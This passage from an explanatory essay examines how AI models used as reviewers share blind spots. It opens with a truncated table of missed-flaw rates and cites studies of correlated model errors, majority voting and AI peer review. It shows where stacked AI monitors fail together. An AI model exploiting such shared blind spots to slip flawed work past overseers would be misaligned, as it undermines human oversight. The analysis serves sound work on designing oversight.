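|---|---|---|---|
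| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

However many reviewers the overseer adds, the share of missed flaws in the third column never falls below 10%.

A second reviewer can leave the overseer worse off. With the usual payoffs and 30% of reports flawed, a second independent reviewer prevents losses of 1.44 per report. If each reviewer also rejects 10% of good work, and these errors are independent, the second reviewer's additional rejections of good work lose 0.63, leaving a net gain of 0.81. With the partly shared blind spot, the net gain falls to 0.17. With the identical blind spot, the overseer loses 0.63, because the second reviewer catches no new flaws but still rejects good work.

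Most of the evidence on whether AI models share blind spots comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, so stronger reviewers may be less independent of one another. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

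In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions (1.3%). If each model got half the questions wrong and their errors were independent, the chance of all 37 failing a particular question would be about one in 137 billion. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, and all models are more likely to fail hard questions, but difficult work is also where an overseer most needs a second opinion.

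Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an overseer who didn't know the law couldn't tell which one. Several opinions from the same model are probably even less independent than opinions from different models. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) combines five reviews of each paper, all written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

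*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives more direct evidence than a multiple-choice test because it examines actual reviews. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' did, but the AI reviewers also raised issues that no human had (26% in the study). An overseer who can get only two reviews would therefore probably do better to ask one person and one AI than two AIs.

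The overseer can measure how much two reviewers' blind spots overlap by giving both the same reports with deliberate flaws and counting the flaws that both miss. The test covers only the kinds of flaw its designer thought to include, so it won't reveal a blind spot that the designer shares with the reviewers.
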